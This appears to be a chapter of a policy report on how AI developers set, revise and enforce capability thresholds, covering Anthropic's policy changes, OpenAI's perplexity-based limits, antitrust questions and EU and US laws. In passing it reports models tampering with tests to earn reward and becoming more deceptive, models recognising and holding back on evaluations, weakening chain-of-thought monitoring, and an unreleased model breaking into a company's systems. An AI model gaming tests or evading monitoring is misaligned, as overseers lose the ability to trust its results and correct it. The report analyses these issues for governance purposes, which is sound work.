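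Anthropic's clause on competitors has become broader over time. In 2023 the company allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. By May 2025 it could do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 2026, still lists an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors" in its contents.

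Google DeepMind states that its framework protects society only if others offer similar protection. This is largely right, but the statement doesn't include what the company will do if others don't. The September 2025 version of the framework is more specific about security. Under it, the company may accept a lower security level for a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker protection.

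Meta's 2025 framework builds a comparison with other models into its threshold. A model is critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Taken literally, this wording could leave two equally dangerous models below the threshold, because the catastrophe could occur with either one.

Even OpenAI's conditions would let it weaken its safeguards considerably. Suppose safeguards at most companies stop 90% of misuse and a newcomer's stop 20%. OpenAI could cut its own to 25% and still be more protective than the newcomer, so the decision would depend on its judgement about overall risk. If other companies with the same clause did the same, the least careful developer would set the standard for the rest.

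That judgement about overall risk would be hard to make. Anthropic could not tell whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed the biological threshold, and a competitor would have known less. Developers keep some safeguards secret, so a rival's model may look less protected than it is. A company that wants to save money or release sooner also has a reason to judge its competitor reckless.

The clauses do have a purpose, because a developer that promised to stay strict whatever its rivals did might lose so many customers that it abandoned the promise altogether. The game with two developers illustrated this pressure. A clause that requires a public announcement is better than a quiet retreat. Letting a company respond to what it expects a rival to do, as Anthropic's 2025 wording did, is much riskier. Koessler and colleagues describe how this could lead to each company behaving recklessly partly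 because it assumes that the others will.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

The safety levels in Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, "implicitly" required it to pause training if its models advanced faster than its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures, the company wrote in a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

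On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its existing Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0, which Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the policy's most significant update yet. The company now keeps one list of safeguards it plans to adopt whatever others do, and a more demanding list that matches capabilities to the safeguards it thinks the whole industry should adopt. It also publishes safety goals, which it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, whereas the previous policy had required it to pause under stated conditions.

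Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy named the ability to enhance or automate sophisticated cyberattacks as a possible source of serious risk, but left the threshold and the safeguards for later because they were "not clear at present". Anterola and colleagues found that version 3.0 removed the category without settling either, although Anthropic kept testing for the capability. Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones. When the government acted against Fable 5 in June, Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold for either side to cite.

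Anthropic (2026) explained its reasons. The thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, particularly in biology, where its models passed most of the quick tests and the slow ones were out of date before they finished. The company had taken precautions anyway, but because it was uncertain, it had only a weak case for asking others to do the same. Governments had moved slowly, and the political mood favoured competition and growth. Some safeguards at the higher levels might also be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND judged that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose.

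The company also listed the policy's successes: it had led the company to build better filters against chemical and biological misuse, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months of the first version.

These reasons explain why Anthropic expected trouble keeping its promise to pause. They are a weaker justification for removing the promise, because it was meant for the situation in which the company could not build adequate safeguards. The remaining argument, from marginal risk, is that one company's pause may not make the world much safer if everyone else carries on. That could be true, but it was also foreseeable in 2023.

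### The reaction

Supporters and critics disagreed about what Anthropic had originally promised. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change by someone at Anthropic, argues that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers made no similar ones. The post accepts that people easily got the impression of Anthropic "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this. In a reply on LessWrong, one person recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company.

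Both accounts can be true. A promise with an escape clause is still a promise, but its value depends on how likely people think the company is to use the clause. Staff had apparently encouraged them to think it unlikely. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many close outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. He asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not.

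The criticism returned in November 2026, just before Anthropic's IPO, when a public statement called it "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The statement mainly accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. That danger is different from misuse, but the organisers also cited the February decision to drop the promise to pause.

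Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models anyway, so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". The pause is good evidence that Anthropic was willing in November 2026. A requirement matters when a company is unwilling, and competitors can't plan around a pause they learn about only when it happens.

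### Learning and backsliding

A developer that revises a threshold usually says it has learned something, and this is often true. Outsiders can ask whether it made the change before a model reached the threshold, whether it published its reasons, and whether anyone outside the company had to approve the change.

Anthropic took care over timing in February, when it announced that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels". Other revisions came closer to the point at which a model reached a threshold. On 14 May 2025, the company narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to need that standard. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may have been, but by then the company had a finished product waiting. The start of testing is therefore a better deadline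 for revisions than the date on which a model officially reaches a threshold, which is too late.

The upper biological threshold is a harder case. In April 2026, Anthropic conceded that many models already met it, read literally. In May, Anthropic (2026) revised the wording "to better track the threat model of concern". It seems fairer to say that the company corrected a sentence that had never described the danger it had in mind than to say that it moved a line its models had crossed. That is only because Anthropic explained the problem before it changed the wording.

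Outsiders can make that sort of judgement when companies publish their reasons. Stelling and colleagues describe two companies that revised their frameworks without clear justification. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments and dropped a promise of external testing of its safeguards. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version merged two cyber thresholds into one and removed their numbers. Accounts differ on how that version changed the role of competitors. Williams and colleagues report that it removed a line making some of the company's measures depend on what rivals did, while Stelling and colleagues report that it introduced competitors' risk as a justification for releases. By contrast, Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with extensive public reasoning for its February rewrite.

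Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) makes some changes easy to follow by keeping the full text of goals that the company has completed or altered. One goal was to build an internal method that was as good as all the company's outside testers combined at finding ways past its biological and chemical filters. The document gives the original deadline of January 2027, the company's moderate confidence that it would succeed, and the October 2026 date on which it declared the goal complete.

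Good reasons don't guarantee a good change, however. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It explained that rushed tests are worse tests, which is sensible, but a company that simply found the deadline inconvenient would give the same explanation.

Outside approval is the test that developers are furthest from passing. Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. Those are useful powers, but they apply to the reports and not to the thresholds. In American aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic failures, and a manufacturer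 that finds it too strict can't change it. (Some laws now put conditions on changing a safety framework, a later subject.)

### "Good, not perfect" thresholds

Developers who set thresholds before they have good evidence will have to make some revisions. Raman and colleagues argue that developers should set them early anyway, because the harms could be devastating and data will remain scarce. They call for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety and can change as tests and safeguards improve. To leave a margin, a developer would act when a model substantially increases a risk, before the increase becomes severe. For a model with downloadable weights, the developer might set the threshold halfway to the ability of a human expert. If a trial gave a range of possible effects, the developer could require the top of the range, not just the average, to be below the threshold.

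A margin makes honest revision easier, because the developer can discover that its line is in the wrong place while there is still some distance to the danger. It also creates pressure to loosen the line. A cautious line will catch some models that turn out to be harmless, and each one gives the developer a fair argument for raising the line a little. Several such moves may use up the margin, since small increases compound (ten increases of 5% make 63%). Stelling and colleagues observe that an explicit limit on risk makes any weakening visible. A developer could get the same benefit by reporting each new model's results against both the original and current thresholds.

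## Finding a measure that competing developers can share

Developers need to know how advanced one another's models are to apply their clauses about competitors honestly, or to agree on a common floor that would make such clauses unnecessary. Currently, each company mostly runs its own tests, and its rivals have to trust the results.

A shared measure has to give equally capable models the same score, whichever companies built them. A company shouldn't be able to change its model's score easily while the model stays just as dangerous. The score has to be available early, because safeguards take months to build. It also has to track the harm the limit is meant to prevent.

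Training compute is the earliest measure available, but it is a poor guide to harm. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). These included models that advanced the state of the art, and all of them would have fallen below the threshold in the American executive order of 2023.

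In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure, perplexity. It is available early and, with some work, can be compared between companies. But developers could game it, and it is only loosely connected to misuse.

### How perplexity works

Perplexity measures only the result of pretraining, the first of two main stages in training a language model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each token in an enormous amount of text from the tokens before it. In the later stage, which includes reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a program, and training reinforces whatever led to success.

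To calculate perplexity, testers give the pretrained model a text that it hasn't seen. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the testers record the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose a text has four tokens and these probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Their product, 1/64, is the probability the model gives to the whole text. The perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8, which means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.8 equally likely options. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

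Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of this number, which they call log-perplexity, cross-entropy loss or loss. Lower is better for both the number and its logarithm. For the four tokens, the loss is 1.04.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) describes pretraining as training a compressor, since text that a model can predict takes less space to store. He thinks that surprising new abilities come mainly from better compression. One number could then measure progress even if AI systems did most of the research. The first column below gives his figures, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the second converts them, assuming he used natural logarithms.

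| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What he associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 and fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further "transformative capabilities" |

The differences apply to every token, so even small ones compound. Over a thousand tokens, GPT-4 assigns the whole text a probability more than 10³⁴ times higher than GPT-3.5 does.

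### The limits OpenAI proposed

Pachocki wants developers to commit to "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone, and they would then agree on the next limit. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. He expects current methods of checking models to get worse as log-perplexity approaches 0.70, and he expects models to get better at recognising tests.

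This resembles an if-then commitment, except that the required safeguard is a scientific advance, which a company can't schedule the way it can budget for better security. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki also doesn't specify where the first limit should be or when it should take effect.

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a broader version. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they want developers to limit how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They suggest using Pachocki's measure, perplexity. This is an odd choice, because even small language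 models were better than people at predicting the next token when Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues tested both in 2022, and a model's lead at that task is a poor indicator of its lead at anything else.

Perplexity's main advantage is timing. A developer knows the score when pretraining ends, before reinforcement learning and release, and can often forecast it before then. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was first author of the 2020 paper that showed how smoothly loss falls as developers add data, computation and model size. Kaplan (2026) still calls loss "an excellent research tool" in his reply to OpenAI, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

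Forecasting the score is easier than forecasting the model's capabilities. Pachocki admits that he doesn't know which capabilities will arrive between scores of 0.68 and 0.70, and that developers may not be testing for them. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score.

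The limit may also have to be ready soon. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined OpenAI's scores for METR, the evaluation nonprofit. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the newer rate and nearly three years at the older one. The faster trend rests on only a few models, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that it results from the way OpenAI measured them. Broad capability indices don't show the same acceleration. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers have offered a hypothesis to explain this gap, which is that models may differ in how well they use multiple output tokens, something perplexity doesn't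 measure.

### Comparing one company's score with another's

Companies divide text into tokens differently, so perplexity per token is not directly comparable across their models. Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. David Manheim, an AI policy researcher, raised this problem on the day of the proposal in a LessWrong post, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026).

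Suppose two models read the same passage, and each has a total loss of 117. The model that divides the passage into 130 tokens scores 0.90 per token. The one that divides it into 170 scores 0.69, which would put it inside Pachocki's window although it predicts the text no better. Dividing the loss by something that doesn't depend on the tokens, such as the number of characters, solves this problem.

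Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam of OpenAI quickly replied that the adjustment wasn't hard to make and that the company hadn't made a specific proposal. They are right that the arithmetic is easy. Manheim also objected to OpenAI's approach, because he thought a company trying in good faith to reach a common rule shouldn't leave its rivals to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair.

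Choosing the test text is harder. OpenAI and Anthropic each used their own source code. Private code is sensible because a public text may already be in a model's training data. But outsiders can then compare only the slopes of the two companies' curves, not the scores themselves, as the Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains.

A neutral body could instead collect text written after every model's training data ends. Ivanov did this for 19 open-weight models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, using web pages, code and miscellaneous text, and adjusted for differences in tokens. The scores on the three kinds of text correlated strongly, so the choice of text may matter less than Ord feared. To test a closed model this way, the body would need access to the pretrained version, which the public never sees. Such access became more realistic in September 2026,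 when Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and Altman promised that OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

### What later training adds

Perplexity leaves out everything a model gains after pretraining. Kaplan illustrated this using models with nearly equal losses. The table, from oaoage, pairs OpenAI's losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal index of overall capability.

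| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

The gap matters for misuse too. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI first treated a model as High for biology during that period, in July 2025. He also notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar perplexity. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, but Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months after GPT-4.5, never did. A perplexity limit that allowed GPT-4.5 would probably have allowed GPT-5.5 too.

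Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among the open-weight models, capability at a fixed perplexity still rose by 6.9 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so a cap on perplexity would at most halve the rate of progress. The range around that estimate is 35% to 75% of the original rate. Closed models may behave differently. Developers also built these models without a cap on perplexity, and under one they would have put more effort into the later stages of training.

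Kaplan worries that they would put that effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. A model that earns rewards for passing a program's tests may learn to tamper with the tests. In experiments that Anthropic published in November 2025, a model that learned to cheat this way also became more deceptive in other situations. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Companies already have strong commercial reasons to use reinforcement learning heavily, so it isn't clear how much further a cap would push them. But the reason for a cap is that people can't adequately monitor AI, so a cap that made models harder to monitor would work against its purpose.

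### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about the money supply, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Until November 2026, developers wanted low perplexity because it indicated successful pretraining. Under a limit, a developer would want its most capable model's perplexity to look high. The relationship between perplexity and capability was observed when nobody had a reason to make perplexity look high, so it may not last.

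A developer could cheat crudely by secretly blending its model's predictions with 5% random guesses during the test, then removing the blend afterwards. This would add about 0.05 to the log-perplexity, enough to move a model from 0.69 to 0.74. An inspector with access to the model would probably notice. Other methods are harder to prove, such as training on less text of the kind that appears in the test. Kaplan thinks that adjustments to training could worsen the score while barely reducing the model's real ability. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that gives the letter Z no chance of appearing. Its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, but it could be brilliant at everything else.

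Manheim, who co-wrote a 2018 paper with Scott Garrabrant on the forms of Goodhart's law, thinks perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives, unless a developer deliberately sabotages its score on a particular dataset. This seems right when outsiders run the test on secret text, but it is much less reassuring when a company calculates the figure on its own code and reports it itself.

### Other measures and other limits

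Kaplan proposes instead to track loss alongside a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also offers to share data with other developers.

Developers using several measures need a rule for combining them. They could, for example, stop when a model crosses any one of the limits. If each of four measures misses a dangerous model 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all four will miss it less than 0.2% of the time. But if each also wrongly flags 10% of harmless models, about a third of harmless models will be flagged at least once. The mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because a model that recognises tests might hold back on several of them. The new measures also bring back the problem of comparison, since AECI is Anthropic's own index and another company would want to know what is in it.

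Zach Stein-Perlman, who has tracked AI companies' safety practices, thinks limiting capability is the wrong approach. In a comment on Manheim's post, he argues that developers holding back their models would keep finding better training methods. Those gains would accumulate and could arrive all at once when the limit ended or when China stole the research. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic raised a similar concern. Stein-Perlman also doubts that anyone could produce strong evidence that it was safe to resume.

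He would rather cap computing power or, failing that, require a delay before developers deploy a new model. A compute cap would restrict research as well as the final training run, and inspectors can count chips more easily than assess ideas. But McCandlish's disclosure suggests how much a company can do with a modest amount of compute. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, prefers perplexity to compute as a measure because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A deployment delay doesn't depend on a score. It could also help against misuse if defenders had the model during the delay and used it to repair their software.

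### Why a general limit would not locate a misuse cut-off

Pachocki's proposal is about general capability and the danger that people lose oversight of AI. Even if every developer measured perplexity honestly, no score would mark the point where a model becomes too dangerous to give to criminals.

Like training compute, perplexity takes no account of safeguards, so Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have the same score. It is also an average, so it doesn't show what a model knows about any one subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues showed in 2025 that developers can filter dangerous biology out of the pretraining data with little effect on a model's general ability. Two models could therefore predict source code equally well while one knew far more about pathogens.

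A general measure could still help with scheduling. A developer that expected its next model to score below 0.70 could book laboratory trials and simulated cyberattacks while pretraining was under way. Those tests, not the perplexity score, would determine which safeguards the developer needed.

Misuse may also be easier to agree on. In his September essay, Amodei ranked possible agreements between governments by difficulty, ABC News reports. He thought a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. He thought it would be harder to agree on testing models before release, and harder still to agree on a speed limit for AI that improves itself.

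### Antitrust law

Even if developers found a measure they all trusted, American competition law might prevent them from agreeing on a limit. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among rivals to hold back better products could well be such an agreement.

In September 2026 Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk and other industry leaders said within days of one another that AI development needed to slow down. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that this public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

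Similar public statements are weak evidence of an agreement. The Supreme Court ruled in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that plaintiffs must allege facts suggesting an agreement, not just parallel behaviour. A signed common limit would be much stronger evidence, and it might violate antitrust law even if it were meant to improve safety. In 1978 the court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would endanger public safety.

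A company can avoid much of this legal risk by acting alone instead of making a joint promise. Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea as one that labs could adopt "individually". But as the two-developer game showed, developers are likely to keep separate promises only if both know that both safeguards are necessary.

Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman says safety work needn't wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Caution is warranted because companies could use an exemption to protect their lead over smaller rivals. With guidance, companies would at least know which conversations are legally safe.

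How courts treat an agreement between competing developers depends largely on what it covers. If the developers share a method for testing safeguards, each can still release its models when it likes, and courts usually weigh the benefits of a safety standard before ruling against it. An agreement not to train a model beyond a log-perplexity of 0.70 looks more like a limit on output, which courts treat far more severely. A misuse threshold that allows release once the safeguards pass a test is closer to a safety standard, although a court might still object if the leading companies had designed the test to exclude newcomers.

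A government could avoid the problem by setting the limit itself, since companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. Official encouragement gives them less protection. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Altman has suggested that discussing perplexity could further its aims. But in 1940, when oil companies that had coordinated their purchases to raise prices claimed that federal officials had known and approved, the Supreme Court rejected that defence.

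## Which thresholds bind: company policies, laws and government orders

Several governments have put rules for advanced AI into law, but the main laws let each developer decide how capable a model must be before stronger safeguards become compulsory. They require the developer to write down its thresholds and, in most cases, to keep to them. The exact wording of company policies therefore matters more than it did when the policies were only promises.

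### What three companies have written about cyberattacks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for cyberattacks. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, has one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage their developers, and automated research, but none for cyberattacks.

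| Policy | Threshold for cyberattacks | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | Safeguards against misuse before release, and stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a general instruction | Development halts until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards |
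| Google | "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" | Stronger security, and a documented safety argument before outside release |
| Anthropic | None in this policy | Nothing required by this policy |

Anthropic deals with California's law in a separate compliance document, so the last row doesn't mean that the company has no cyber threshold anywhere.

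OpenAI defines its thresholds by what a model can do, while Google defines its threshold by how much harm the model would add compared with a world without generative AI. Anterola and colleagues think OpenAI's High threshold and Google's threshold target roughly the same harm, which makes a common threshold at that level feasible, but they note that a model could cross OpenAI's without crossing Google's.

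Suppose a model can automatically find and exploit serious flaws in the software that small firms use to run their websites. That fits OpenAI's High. Now suppose analysts expect criminals to use the model for 2,000 extra successful attacks a year, at $50,000 each. The added harm is $100 million. Google doesn't define "severe scale", but if it meant $1 billion, this model would fall well short. OpenAI would have to build safeguards before releasing it. Google would treat it as posing an acceptable risk, and has no lower cyber level that might catch it. (In April 2026 the company added a lower "tracked" level for biological and similar weapons, but not for cyberattacks.)

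The reverse could happen too. A model might be unable to attack anything by itself but coach moderately skilled criminals through break-ins at hospitals. If it led to 500 extra successful break-ins that each did $4 million in damage, the added harm would be $2 billion, enough to cross the line that the first model missed. It's debatable whether OpenAI would rate the model High. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum GreaterWrong, calls the High threshold "pretty vague" and raises the concern that AI might massively help human hackers before it automates their work. OpenAI's wording gives automation only as an example of removing bottlenecks, so the company could count coaching as well but wouldn't have to.

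Google's baseline is fixed, but when the company decides whether to release a model that has crossed a threshold, it may consider whether other public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards. Google also sets "alert thresholds", which a model is meant to reach before the actual threshold. If a model reaches an alert threshold and Google judges that it is still far from the actual one, the company's response may include moving the alert threshold. This is sensible if the alert threshold was badly placed, but an outsider would have trouble telling whether Google moved it for that reason or out of impatience.

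### Counting and grading the policies

Of the twelve policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine set capability thresholds and nine set conditions for halting deployment, but only eight do both. Magic's policy lacks the deployment conditions, and the policy of Naver, a South Korean company, lacks the thresholds. Six of the eight that do both also state when the company would halt development: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi.

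METR's count dates from December 2025, two months before Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. Anthropic still promises to delay models in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over every competitor. But these promises apply only to models that could replace its research staff or that help to double the pace of AI progress, so they would not delay a model just for being very good at hacking.

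A policy can contain all these elements and still commit a company to little. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks, and the results ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. If every company adopted the best existing practice on each point, the median would triple to 54%.

The grades measure only the documents, so a careful company would score badly if its document lacked detail. The benchmark is also demanding for a young industry. Stelling and colleagues looked for the features an outsider would need to hold a company to its commitments. They found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in the provisions for important decisions, including whether to pause development. They conclude that the frameworks work better as internal tools than as a way to hold companies to account.

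### OpenAI at its own Critical line

OpenAI's handling of Astra is the best available example of a published threshold changing what a company did, and it also shows how much control the company kept.

OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It required extra monitoring whenever the model used software tools. This monitoring took substantial computing power, about 20% as much as the work it covered, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The threshold clearly played a part in these precautions, but OpenAI had other reasons for caution, because another of its unreleased models had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

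However, the framework required OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, and the version published in 2025 did not specify any. In August 2026 OpenAI stopped some work and continued smaller training runs under stricter controls. In September it published a post formally declaring Astra Critical and the safeguards sufficient for release, so the declaration required no further halt. OpenAI may well have followed the intent of its rule, and perhaps the exact wording. Nobody outside the company could check, because OpenAI itself decided when the model had reached the Critical level, what the safeguards had to achieve and when they had achieved it.

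OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests of attempts to get round its protections, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers of protection should catch some of the remaining 8.5%. But the framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it gives no figure for deciding whether 91.5% is enough. The company is now rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

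### The European Union

Under the EU AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model reaches the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations or the provider learns that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also classify models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The duties for systemic-risk models have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to postpone parts of the Act mainly concerned high-risk uses, such as recruitment software, and did not change these dates.

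The compute threshold only determines which providers must manage their risks, and the Act's code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how they can do it. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a provider that doesn't sign must find another way to show that it complies with the Act.

Under the code, providers define "risk tiers" for each systemic risk, based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier that the model hasn't reached yet. The provider must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and may go ahead only if it is. The code therefore requires thresholds but lets each provider choose where to set them. It also calls for "state of the art" methods of modelling risk without defining the term, and Jackson and colleagues report that experts don't agree on what those methods are.

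OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for the European code and California's law. It has three tiers for cyberattacks. The middle tier closely follows OpenAI's High threshold, and the top tier repeats its Critical threshold almost word for word. OpenAI calls the tiers measurable, but the examples for the middle tier include "consistency in operations", with no test or score attached.

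The code's requirement for an unreached tier is a clever answer to scales that run out of levels, and OpenAI may already fall short of it. By the company's own account, Astra meets the description of the top cyber tier in the document published in May 2026. To satisfy the code, OpenAI would need to add a higher tier.

The two OpenAI documents also define serious harm differently. In the legal document, serious harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. That financial figure is less than a hundredth of the one in the *Preparedness Framework*, yet the cyber thresholds are nearly the same. This suggests that OpenAI didn't derive the thresholds from either figure.

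### California, New York and Illinois

Williams and Freund note that company policies were a foundation for these laws, which helps explain why the laws refer to them. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations, unless exempted, and others the Commission adds | Assess and reduce systemic risk, report serious incidents, secure the model |
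| California, SB 53 | Fullest duties for developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with annual revenue over $500 million | Publish and follow a framework, report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers with annual revenue over $500 million | Publish a framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large developers | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

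California and New York both define a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. This definition specifies only severity. A risk threshold also needs a probability, and neither law sets how likely such a disaster may be before a developer must hold a model back.

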